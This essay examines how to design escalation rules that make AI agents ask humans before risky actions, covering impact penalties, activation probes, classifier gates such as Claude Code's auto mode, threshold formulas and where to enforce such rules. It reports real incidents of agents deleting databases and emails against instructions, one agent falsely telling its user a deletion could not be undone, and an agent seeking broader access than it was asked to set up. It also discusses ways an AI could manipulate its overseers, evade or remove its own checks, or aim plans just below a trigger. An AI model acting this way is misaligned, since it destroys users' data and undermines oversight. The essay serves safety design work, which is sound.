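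A trigger set at 5 would report the deletion but not the renaming. The score doesn't depend on the agent's task, so a fault in the agent's main goal won't necessarily hide the damage.

The test goals have arbitrary units too, and Turner and colleagues deal with this by dividing the score by a reference amount, such as the score of a mild action. Here the deletion has 34 times the impact of renaming a file, and this ratio stays the same if the designer multiplies all three goals by 100 or adds the same constant to each. Rescaling only one goal does change the ratio. Scoring bookings out of 100 instead of 10 would raise it to 196, so the designer still has to decide how much each goal should count.

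Gains in an agent's capability count as well as losses because a much more capable agent may be harder to correct. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that hides in the factory to avoid a shutdown. It can then pursue almost any goal better than if its overseers had switched it off, so a measure that counted only losses would miss the problem. Similarly, a user at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The role wouldn't have broken anything, but it would have greatly increased what its holder could do.

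Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent could push a crate into a corner from which nothing could retrieve it. In another, it could disable its own off switch. The full method got the best result in all five, while an ordinary learning agent did so in only two. The version that counted only losses failed the off-switch test. The test goals were random, and the agent behaved well with as few as five. This suggests that, at least in worlds this simple, actions that damage one goal often damage others that seem unrelated.

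A version that looked only one step ahead also failed the off-switch test. If the shutdown is two steps away, looking one step ahead shows little difference between disabling the switch now and disabling it one step later. With the settings in the experiments, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250. The successful version used a model of the grid world to look nine steps ahead. Nobody has a comparably accurate model of a company's computer systems, let alone of Albert's programmers.

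The method compares each step with doing nothing at that moment, so it can also miss a large change made in small steps. An agent that deleted the database in 34 stages might score only 0.5 at each stage. An escalation trigger would again need to use a running total of the scores.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses scores from any set of reviewers, such as smaller AI models, in place of the test goals. An action's penalty is the total difference between the reviewers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious alternative. The agent takes the action only if its advantage outweighs the penalty. This becomes an escalation rule if the cautious alternative is to ask a human.

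The weight on the penalty rises automatically after each harmful outcome and falls slightly after each safe one, until harm occurs at a rate the designer has chosen. Overman and Bayati tried this on 300 real software problems. For each, a Claude model wrote three patches, and about half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Always choosing the thorough patch let in a flaw on 55% of problems. With a target of 5% and ten calls to a weaker model as reviewers, the rate was 5.0%. But the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, only slightly above the 12.0% from always choosing the most minimal patch.

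The method learns from harm that has already happened, so Overman and Bayati don't consider it well suited to very rare catastrophes. In their experiment, one harmful outcome raised the weight by 0.285 and each safe one lowered it by 0.015, so nineteen safe outcomes cancelled the effect of a harmful one. A company that loses its database once in 10,000 actions would get little protection, because the weight would return to its earlier level long before the next loss.

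### Signals inside the model

Another approach is to look for signs of high stakes in the model's internal state. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which a small classifier called a probe can read. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognise conversations in which the model's output could lead to significant harm. They used GPT-4o to write the training examples, which ranged from dangerous negligence on a construction site to an argument about where to have dinner.

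A probe uses activations the model already computes, so running it takes about a millionth of the compute needed for a separate language model that does the job about equally well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites this work as evidence that probes can be reliable monitors, often detecting trouble earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text.

On six datasets unlike the training data, the best probes scored a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time on average. This figure overstates how useful the probes would be for an escalation rule, which has to work at a particular threshold. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. The test was also easier than real use, because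 the researchers had removed conversations whose stakes were ambiguous.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap with a monitor that combined activations with visible text. On the high-stakes data, the monitor ranked pairs correctly 95.7% of the time but caught only 64% of high-stakes cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Gao also worked out how false alarms build up over repeated checks of an agent. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one.

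Some of the probe's mistakes came from individual words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed "emergency". It could also classify requests for "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes, as well as a request for instructions on harassing people that followed one for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that "high-stakes" is a fuzzy label and that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of it.

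They recommend using probes as a first filter. In one test, a larger model reviewed only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain. Together, the probe and the larger model did as well as the larger model did alone on every case.

A probe might detect an agent's concern even if the agent doesn't mention it. But Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so they can't add information the input lacked. If nothing the PocketOS agent had read connected the storage volume with the live database, no probe could have found the connection in its activations.

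### A second model as judge

A second model can judge what an action means in context, which a list can't do. Claude Code's classifier works from more than twenty rules covering irreversible losses, weakened security, use of untrusted sources and harm to shared systems. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic illustrates what it should block with five examples adapted from the company's log of incidents:

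| The situation | What the agent tried | Why the classifier should block it |
|---|---|---|
| The user said to "clean up old branches" of a project | To delete a batch of branches from the shared server | The deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local copies |
| A login failed partway through a task | To search settings and files for other access tokens | The tokens may belong to a different task |
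| The user said "cancel my job" | To delete the job with the most similar name | It may be someone else's job |
| The agent wanted help debugging a script | To post the script on a code-sharing site | The script may be confidential |
| A safety check stopped a software release | To try again with the check turned off | The release could damage shared systems |

The failed login closely resembles the start of the PocketOS incident. In all five cases, the harm depends on facts outside the command, such as who owns the job.

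The classifier missed about one in six dangerous actions in a small test set from real sessions. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

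An escalation rule can avoid this mistake by leaving consent out of the trigger. It would report every action above a certain level of danger and ask the user whether they had meant it. Anthropic tested a similar approach in one variant of its classifier, which saw the agent's actions but none of the user's messages. This variant missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. That is a serious fault in a system that blocks actions, but in one that asks the user, it leads only to an unnecessary question. It therefore makes sense to ignore consent for the few actions that could do the most damage and consider it for the rest.

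Danger is still hard to judge when it isn't apparent from the command itself. Wu and colleagues propose running the command first. Their system, Caper, copies the agent's working environment, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives a second model a short report of what changed. If the second model rejects the command, Caper restores the environment from the copy. In one case, a user asked for a routine database update that also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the second model blocked the command.

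To test whether the report helped, Wu and colleagues paired each of their 102 dangerous tasks with a twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report, the second model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked only 1.0% of them, and it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Asking the model to predict the effects, rather than showing it the report, reduced harm at least as much, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

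A trial run in a copy only reveals effects that stay inside the copy. The PocketOS deletion happened on Railway's servers, so a trial run with the network disconnected would have shown an attempt to contact Railway but not the loss of the database. Harmful software could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it was over.

### Planning around the programmers' reactions

A list of actions that require escalation would probably not have stopped Albert, because its programmers expect it to show them slides and the danger was in the slides' purpose. The participant in the Albert thread who would have suspended Albert to disk proposed a trigger based on its thinking, which would apply whenever Albert tried to find the best option within a prediction of how the programmers will react.

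The objection was that Albert also makes such predictions when it only wants to learn something from its programmers. Albert modelled their reactions to the honest slides as well as the manipulative ones. Even a report to the overseers would set off the trigger if the agent had to work out how to make the report clear.

Another participant argued that anyone who can reliably predict your reaction cannot avoid manipulating you, since even choosing slides over plain text will affect your decision. If so, manipulation is a matter of degree, and this trigger needs a threshold like any other. A stricter proposal would bar a friendly AI from ever simulating ways to manipulate people. Its critics asked how the AI could then know whether honesty was the better choice.

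A narrower trigger could flag plans that work only if the overseers don't know about them. Albert's honest slides would work just as well if the programmers had read its reasoning, but the manipulative slides would probably fail once the programmers knew that Albert had chosen the phrases to remind them of horror films. Most ordinary questions wouldn't set off this trigger, because they don't depend on concealment.

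It would need to read the agent's reasoning, however, and would fail if what it read was incomplete or misleading. Anthropic keeps Claude's explanations from its classifier so that they can't lead it to allow something dangerous. Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's written reasoning as a separate safeguard, which could catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning shows a bad intention. The PocketOS agent would have passed that check, since it apparently had no bad intention. An escalation rule meant to cover both this agent and Albert would need separate triggers for actions and intentions, either of which could send a report on its own.

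## Setting how often the AI must ask

Most triggers produce a score, such as a probe's estimate of the stakes, and the designer has to choose the score at which the agent must ask. A low threshold catches more dangerous actions but interrupts people more often. With rough figures for the harm from a missed dangerous action and the burden of an interruption, a designer can calculate where the threshold should be.

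### Weighing the loss against the interruption

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let q be the chance that the overseer catches a wrong action when asked, and c the loss from interrupting the overseer.

- Acting without asking has an expected cost of p × L.
- Asking first has an expected cost of c + p × (1 − q) × L, because the overseer lets some wrong actions through.

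Asking has a lower expected loss when p × L × q is greater than c, so the agent should ask whenever p exceeds c / (L × q).

Suppose a bad database command would cost $10,000 and each question takes up $5 of an engineer's time. If the engineer catches 90% of bad commands, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,800. Real overseers may catch far fewer. In a trial by Anthropic, paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the agent should ask only when the chance of a mistake is above 0.37%, or about 1 in 270.

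An inattentive overseer therefore justifies fewer questions. But too many questions also make people less attentive, so lowering the threshold may lower q.

The formula also assumes the overseer never blocks a good action. If the engineer wrongly refused 2% of good commands, and each refusal cost $100 in delays, asking would cost about $7 instead of $5. The threshold for the attentive engineer would rise to about 0.08%.

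The calculation is different if the overseer takes over the task instead of checking a proposed action. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can hand its work to a more reliable senior one. At the last step, the junior agent should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − c/L, where q is now the senior agent's chance of being right. With q at 90% and the same costs as before, the junior agent should escalate only if its chance of error is above about 10%. This threshold is much higher than the first formula's because a senior agent that redoes the work can introduce new mistakes, while a reviewer can only stop existing ones. The junior agent should also escalate more readily when it has many steps left, since handing over the task saves the cost of those steps.

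### Who estimates the chance of a mistake

An agent could apply the formula to itself if it knew p. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tests how well language models do this. It first proves that, if the overseer is always right, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. In the database example, the agent should escalate any command it is less than 99.95% sure of. The proof also assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate.

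Researchers asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They also gave each model the accuracy of a simple prediction rule in similar cases. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that they would escalate more than half the time even if the prediction was certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold well. When the researchers removed the accuracy figures, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation, by up to 41 percentage points.

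Telling a model how much worse a wrong answer was than escalating helped, especially if the model also had time to reason. When the prompt said that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, the correct threshold was 75% accuracy. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1% with this information and more reasoning. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time when it was given the accuracy figure, p, but only about 84% of the time when it had to guess p.

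With $10,000 at stake, the right choice can depend on whether the chance of a mistake, p, is 0.05% or 0.5%. A model can't make that distinction if its estimates of its own accuracy are off by tens of percentage points. A designer can instead estimate p for a category of actions from past records. If 1 in 500 deletions of production data has been a mistake, then p is 0.2%, and the agent should send every deletion of production data to an engineer who catches 90% of mistakes. This is one reason to make escalation mandatory for the category, regardless of the agent's estimate for a particular deletion.

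### When several agents share one overseer

The harm done by an interruption also depends on what else the overseer has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who could supply it. For example, one coding agent might need to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, while another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each agent can search existing records, ask the person, or continue with other parts of its task.

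Wang and colleagues proved that no policy that treats each agent separately is optimal. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can carry on while the person answers. But if it asks a question it could have answered itself, it may delay another agent that has no alternative to asking. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask.

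The study was about missing information rather than dangerous actions, and it assumed that the person's answers were always right. The queue also matters for an escalation rule, particularly one that holds actions until they are approved. Suppose two actions are waiting, one costing $50 for each hour of delay and the other $5, and the overseer needs an hour to review each. Reviewing the urgent one first costs $60 in delays, while the other order costs $105.

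A company might also have its AI ask less often when staff are busy. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staffing is tight. The formula supports this for modest losses. If c rises from $5 to $50, the threshold for a $10,000 loss rises from 0.06% to 0.56%. For a $1 million loss, the threshold is still below 0.006% even when c is $50, so tight staffing is a poor reason to stop asking about the most damaging actions.

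### Whether questions can ever become rare

An agent in a new environment has no record to estimate p from, and it can't safely learn by trial and error if one mistake could be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows how often such an agent has to ask.

In each round of the model, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which the agent never sees. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities across all rounds, and the agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The model also assumes "local generalization", meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one.

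Plaut and colleagues proved that asking rarely is not safe in general. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks its mentor falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some environments the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

For example, suppose an agent faces a range of situations divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. Over a million rounds, the agent asks 1,000 questions, which cover at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. If each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

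This environment is so hard because the mentor's answers follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues showed that both questions and regret can become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of answers is matched by some policy in the family. For example, the family of policies that approve payments up to some limit has a VC dimension of 1. For any one payment, some policies approve it and others refuse it, but for two different payments, no policy approves the larger and refuses the smaller. The VC dimension is 10,000 in the example with 10,000 sections, and in the proof it grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

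A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations arrive with some randomness. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Payment limits have an infinite Littlestone dimension if amounts can be divided without limit, because the adversary can always pick a payment between the largest one approved and the smallest one refused so far.

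The algorithm in the proof has two parts. The first limits the number of mistakes by learning to predict the mentor. It asks in randomly chosen rounds and gives more weight to policies that match the answers. The second limits the danger of each mistake by asking whenever the situation is too different from every recorded case in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

Suppose it takes n numbers to describe a situation and there are T rounds. Leaving out constants, the main bounds are:

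- Regret is at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, which falls to zero as T grows.
- The number of questions is at most about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T, which grows more slowly than T, so the share of rounds with a question also falls to zero.

This result covers only avoiding catastrophe, but a useful agent also has work to do, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to this case. The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. The agent's first action leads to either high rewards forever or low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which action does which unless it has a good mentor to ask.

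They compared the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same place and makes their own choices. An agent that ends up in Hell therefore gets no credit for doing as well as possible there. They proved that, under similar learnability conditions, the agent's average shortfall per round and its rate of asking both fall to zero. The bounds on the total shortfall and the total number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

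The share of rounds in which the agent asks can fall extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after a million rounds the bound allows questions in about 3% of rounds if one number describes each situation, and in about 53% if it takes ten. With ten numbers, getting down to 10% would take 10²² rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that giving the agent some data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

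A designer could still have the agent ask about unfamiliar situations, whether or not it is uncertain. For example, an agent might have to report the first time it uses a new access token. The PocketOS agent was using a new token, so this rule might have caught it.

### What it costs to have fewer false alarms

Designers of working systems usually choose a threshold by measuring errors. Claude Code's classifier, which Anthropic described in March 2026, decides in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

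Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on the 52 dangerous actions in the test set mentioned earlier. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. Because the test set was so small, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

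How many errors this means depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them are dangerous (the 20 is invented for this example).

| | False alarms | Dangerous actions missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | about 848 | about 1 | 2% |
| Both stages | about 40 | about 3 | 29% |

The second stage removes about 810 alarms but lets through about two more dangerous actions. If a person reviewed every alarm at $5 each, the second stage would save roughly $4,050. If each dangerous action cost $10,000 and the person caught 90% of those they saw, the extra misses would cost about $18,700, so it would be better to send the person every first-stage alarm. If the person caught only 13.6%, the extra misses would cost about $2,800, and the second stage would be worth using.

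The answer also depends on the invented figure for how many actions are dangerous. If only 2 in 10,000 were, the second stage would be worth using even for the attentive reviewer. A designer therefore needs the classifier's error rates and an estimate of how often the agent does something dangerous.

Claude Code can have a higher rate of false alarms than a system that interrupts a person for every alarm, because most of them lead only to a retry. But a user who had to wait through hundreds of unnecessary retries would still have a reason to turn the classifier off.

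### How much autonomy people already grant

People change how closely they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, looked at how people used Claude Code when it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

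Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for problems instead. They may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Either way, watching is a poor defence against fast, irreversible actions such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it. But only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions are useful, but how often an agent asks them is a poor measure of how reliably it escalates dangerous actions to a human.

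The study also covered almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Only 0.8% of these appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that had to ask before every irreversible action would ask about 80 times in 10,000 actions, or about a tenth as often as the first stage of the classifier raises an alarm. The average may not apply to a particular agent, since one whose job is to send emails would have to ask constantly.

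From these findings, Anthropic argued that regulators shouldn't require humans to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wanted rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. This is a good argument against a very low threshold for all actions, but a much weaker one against requiring approval for a few irreversible actions, where intervening afterwards may be too late.

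Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS incident, has also moved away from asking about every step. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a classifier that is more lenient when the stakes are low. Before deciding, it can open files, such as a script the agent wants to run. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent responds to most blocks by finding another route. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Previously, some of Cursor's business customers had about 40% of actions blocked.

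The last two figures aren't comparable, since one counts chats and the other counts actions, and they don't show how many dangerous actions get through. Cursor looked for unclear instructions by running the classifier repeatedly on the same action and checking for inconsistent answers, such as allowing it six times and blocking it four. An escalation rule with unclear instructions would sometimes report an action and sometimes let the same action pass.

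### From human approval to an automated check

Anthropic introduced the classifier on 24 March 2026 as an optional "auto mode" and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. It then became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August. Enterprise customers could still choose whether to adopt it. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

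The main argument for the change is that users had come to approve requests out of habit. They approved 97% of permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. But when Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few important questions than to many small ones.

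In the trial where people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

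High-stakes decisions may still warrant human review. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. In August, it still recommended that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The threshold formula shows when a second check is worthwhile. Suppose 1% of actions of some kind are wrong. If the classifier catches 89% of the mistakes, about 0.11% of the actions it allows are still wrong. If an engineer would catch 90% of the remaining mistakes and each mistake would cost $10,000, the engineer should review the allowed actions, because 0.11% is above the threshold of 0.06%.

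A typical user may do much worse at catching the mistakes that the classifier misses. In Anthropic's trial, people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, or about 5%. At that rate, the threshold for a $10,000 loss is about 1%, so asking isn't worthwhile. For a $1 million loss, the threshold is about 0.01%, so asking is worthwhile even though the user will usually miss the mistake. A company could therefore leave most actions to the classifier and require human approval for the few that could ruin the company, preferably from someone with time to check them properly.

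### Relaxing the rule as the agent proves reliable

A designer can start with a strict rule and relax it as the agent builds up a good record. If an agent has taken N similar actions without a mistake, the designer can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/N. To show that the rate is below the 0.06% threshold for a $10,000 loss, the agent would need about 5,400 actions without a mistake. For a $1 million loss, it would need about 540,000.

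An agent could build up the shorter record in routine work, but it is unlikely to carry out half a million supervised deletions of production databases. The record also has to come from similar actions by the same version of the agent. Thousands of successful file edits are little evidence that it can be trusted with a database, and a new model may make mistakes that the old one didn't. The designer can therefore relax the rule fairly quickly for common actions with modest consequences, but may never have enough evidence to relax it for rare actions that could be disastrous.

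## Putting the rule where neither the AI nor its users can switch it off

Even a well-chosen threshold does nothing once somebody has switched the rule off. The hardest version of this problem is an AI that rewrites its own code, which readers of Yudkowsky's essay on ethical injunctions raised with him in 2008. One of them, Tyrrell McAllister, asked whether an injunction was in effect a second, simpler AI watching the main AI, which couldn't modify the watcher until it matured. McAllister doubted that this would work, because the programmers could tell the watcher to shut the main AI down for evading the injunction, but they would have to describe in advance what counts as evasion. An AI cleverer than they are would probably find a way that fits none of their descriptions. People do something similar when they decide that taking goods from a shop isn't really stealing, because the shop exploited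 its workers and never rightfully owned the goods.

Yudkowsky replied that there was no AI inside the AI. His injunction depends on the error being simpler to describe than the reasoning that produces it, and on having direct access to how the AI represents its own decisions. An outside observer might not realise that a series of actions would end in torture, but an intention to have someone tortured, or to bypass the injunction, would be recognisable inside the system. The response could be as simple as suspending the AI to disk, which requires no intelligence that the AI could argue with.

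McAllister answered that an AI under such tests would constantly look for plans that don't set them off. Programmers often want this, because much ethical reasoning consists of finding a harmless way to get something done. But they can't rely on an unfinished AI to tell a harmless plan from one they would have forbidden if they had thought of it. An agent under an escalation rule could similarly settle on plans that score just below the threshold.

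When an AI writes a new version of itself, it has to decide whether to include the injunction. Yudkowsky expected a sound AI to repeat the reasoning that justified the injunction, and so to keep it. He thought a decision to drop it might be recognisable too, and might trigger another shutdown. But the check on that decision is also part of the code the AI is rewriting, so it needs its own check. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't yet know how to resolve this recursion. He also rejected the obvious shortcut, an injunction that takes control of the code to preserve itself, because he found it frightening.

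Another reader pointed out that a controlled shutdown relies on software that everyone should by then presume is corrupted, and preferred cutting the power. Designers of today's agents have a milder option that also avoids relying on the AI's own software. They can put the escalation rule in the tools and accounts the agent acts through, which other people control and where the agent can't rewrite it. This helps because designers can't read a model's decisions directly and have only partial signals, such as probes.

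### Five places for the rule

| Place | Who can change it | How it can disappear by accident | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Anyone who writes to the agent | The agent loses it or disregards it during a long task | Almost nothing |
| A trained habit | The model's developer, through further training | A new model, or training for another purpose, weakens it | Training, and new tests for every model |
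| Code inside the agent's program | Whoever maintains the program, and an agent that can edit it | An update drops the check, or a new tool doesn't call it | Separate engineering for each program |
| A gate in front of the tools | The operator's administrators, and users if they allow it | Someone overwrites the default settings, or a tool connects by another route | Delays, false alarms and missing context |
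| Credentials that only a human holds | The person who holds them | Someone leaves a copy where the agent can read it | Work stops until that person is available |

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how to control what agents do. They don't count a prompt or a trained policy as an enforcement point. Enforcement needs something independent of the model that can refuse an action the model proposes and record the refusal. They still consider training useful because a well-trained model makes fewer bad proposals for the other checks to catch.

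### Instructions to ask first

Two accidents show how an instruction can fail. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a trial by Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a freeze on all changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted violating them. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't roll back the deletion.

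The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". An agent working on the development copy would then be unable to reach the live data, regardless of how it had understood a freeze.

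The second accident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. The shortened version left out her instruction.

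The agent started deleting emails. Yue sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, three of them orders to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

Replit's agent apparently disregarded an instruction it still had, whereas Yue's agent had lost its instruction. The second failure is a particular problem for an escalation rule because compaction happens on long tasks with a lot of material, so the instruction is most likely to be lost when the agent could destroy the most.

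A gate that takes its instructions from the conversation can also lose them. *Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, explains that if a user says "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to push code to the shared server. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so the block disappears if compaction removes the user's message. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a written rule.

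Training can help a model remember such instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them for this helped. But training only makes a model more likely to ask, and nobody can verify how the model will behave on every input. Surapani and colleagues add that training optimises a stand-in for what the designers wanted, so the model may learn to satisfy the stand-in instead. Other parts of a product can also make the model less likely to ask. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

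### A check in the agent's own program

A language model can act on a computer only through a surrounding program, which can check the model's commands before passing them on. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, this program enforces the permission rules. An instruction in the prompt can affect what Claude tries to do, but it doesn't change what the program allows.

However, this program usually runs on the user's computer, alongside the files the agent edits. Claude Code therefore keeps a list of protected files, which includes its own settings. A user's standing permission to edit files doesn't cover these files. In auto mode, an attempt to change one goes to the classifier, which has built-in rules to block changes to the agent's own permissions and attempts to disable logging.

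This is a small, practical version of Yudkowsky's recursion, because the settings that control the check need their own check. A second model's judgement is a weak final check. Claude Code also has restricted sessions, in which the classifier can't approve any changes to protected files. A mandatory escalation rule needs this restriction, since an agent has no routine reason to edit the rule it works under.

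### How Anthropic's gate works

The classifier in auto mode is the best-documented gate in wide use. It receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the commands the agent is trying to run. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or the text that tools return, such as web pages. Hostile instructions on a web page may mislead the agent, but they can't reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic gave the classifier both the reasoning and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of dangerous actions.

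A drawback of this arrangement is that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

Many Claude Code users have written rules that let any shell command or Python program run without approval. Such a rule would let most dangerous commands bypass the classifier, so Claude Code suspends these broad rules when a session enters auto mode. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run one particular test command. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of over-broad rules will always be incomplete.

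Another gap appears when the main agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents. Suppose a user asks for a list of old branches in a project, and the main agent tells a sub-agent to delete them. To the sub-agent, the main agent's message looks like a request from the user, so the deletion seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the hand-over, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It then checks each of the sub-agent's actions as usual. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case something the sub-agent read misled it. This review can only attach a warning, and the main agent still receives the results.

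When the classifier blocks an action, the user gets a notification but doesn't have to respond. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, and users can't change these limits. If false alarms were independent and occurred at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. But according to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. False alarms evidently come in clusters, so many of the cases that reach a person this way will be harmless.

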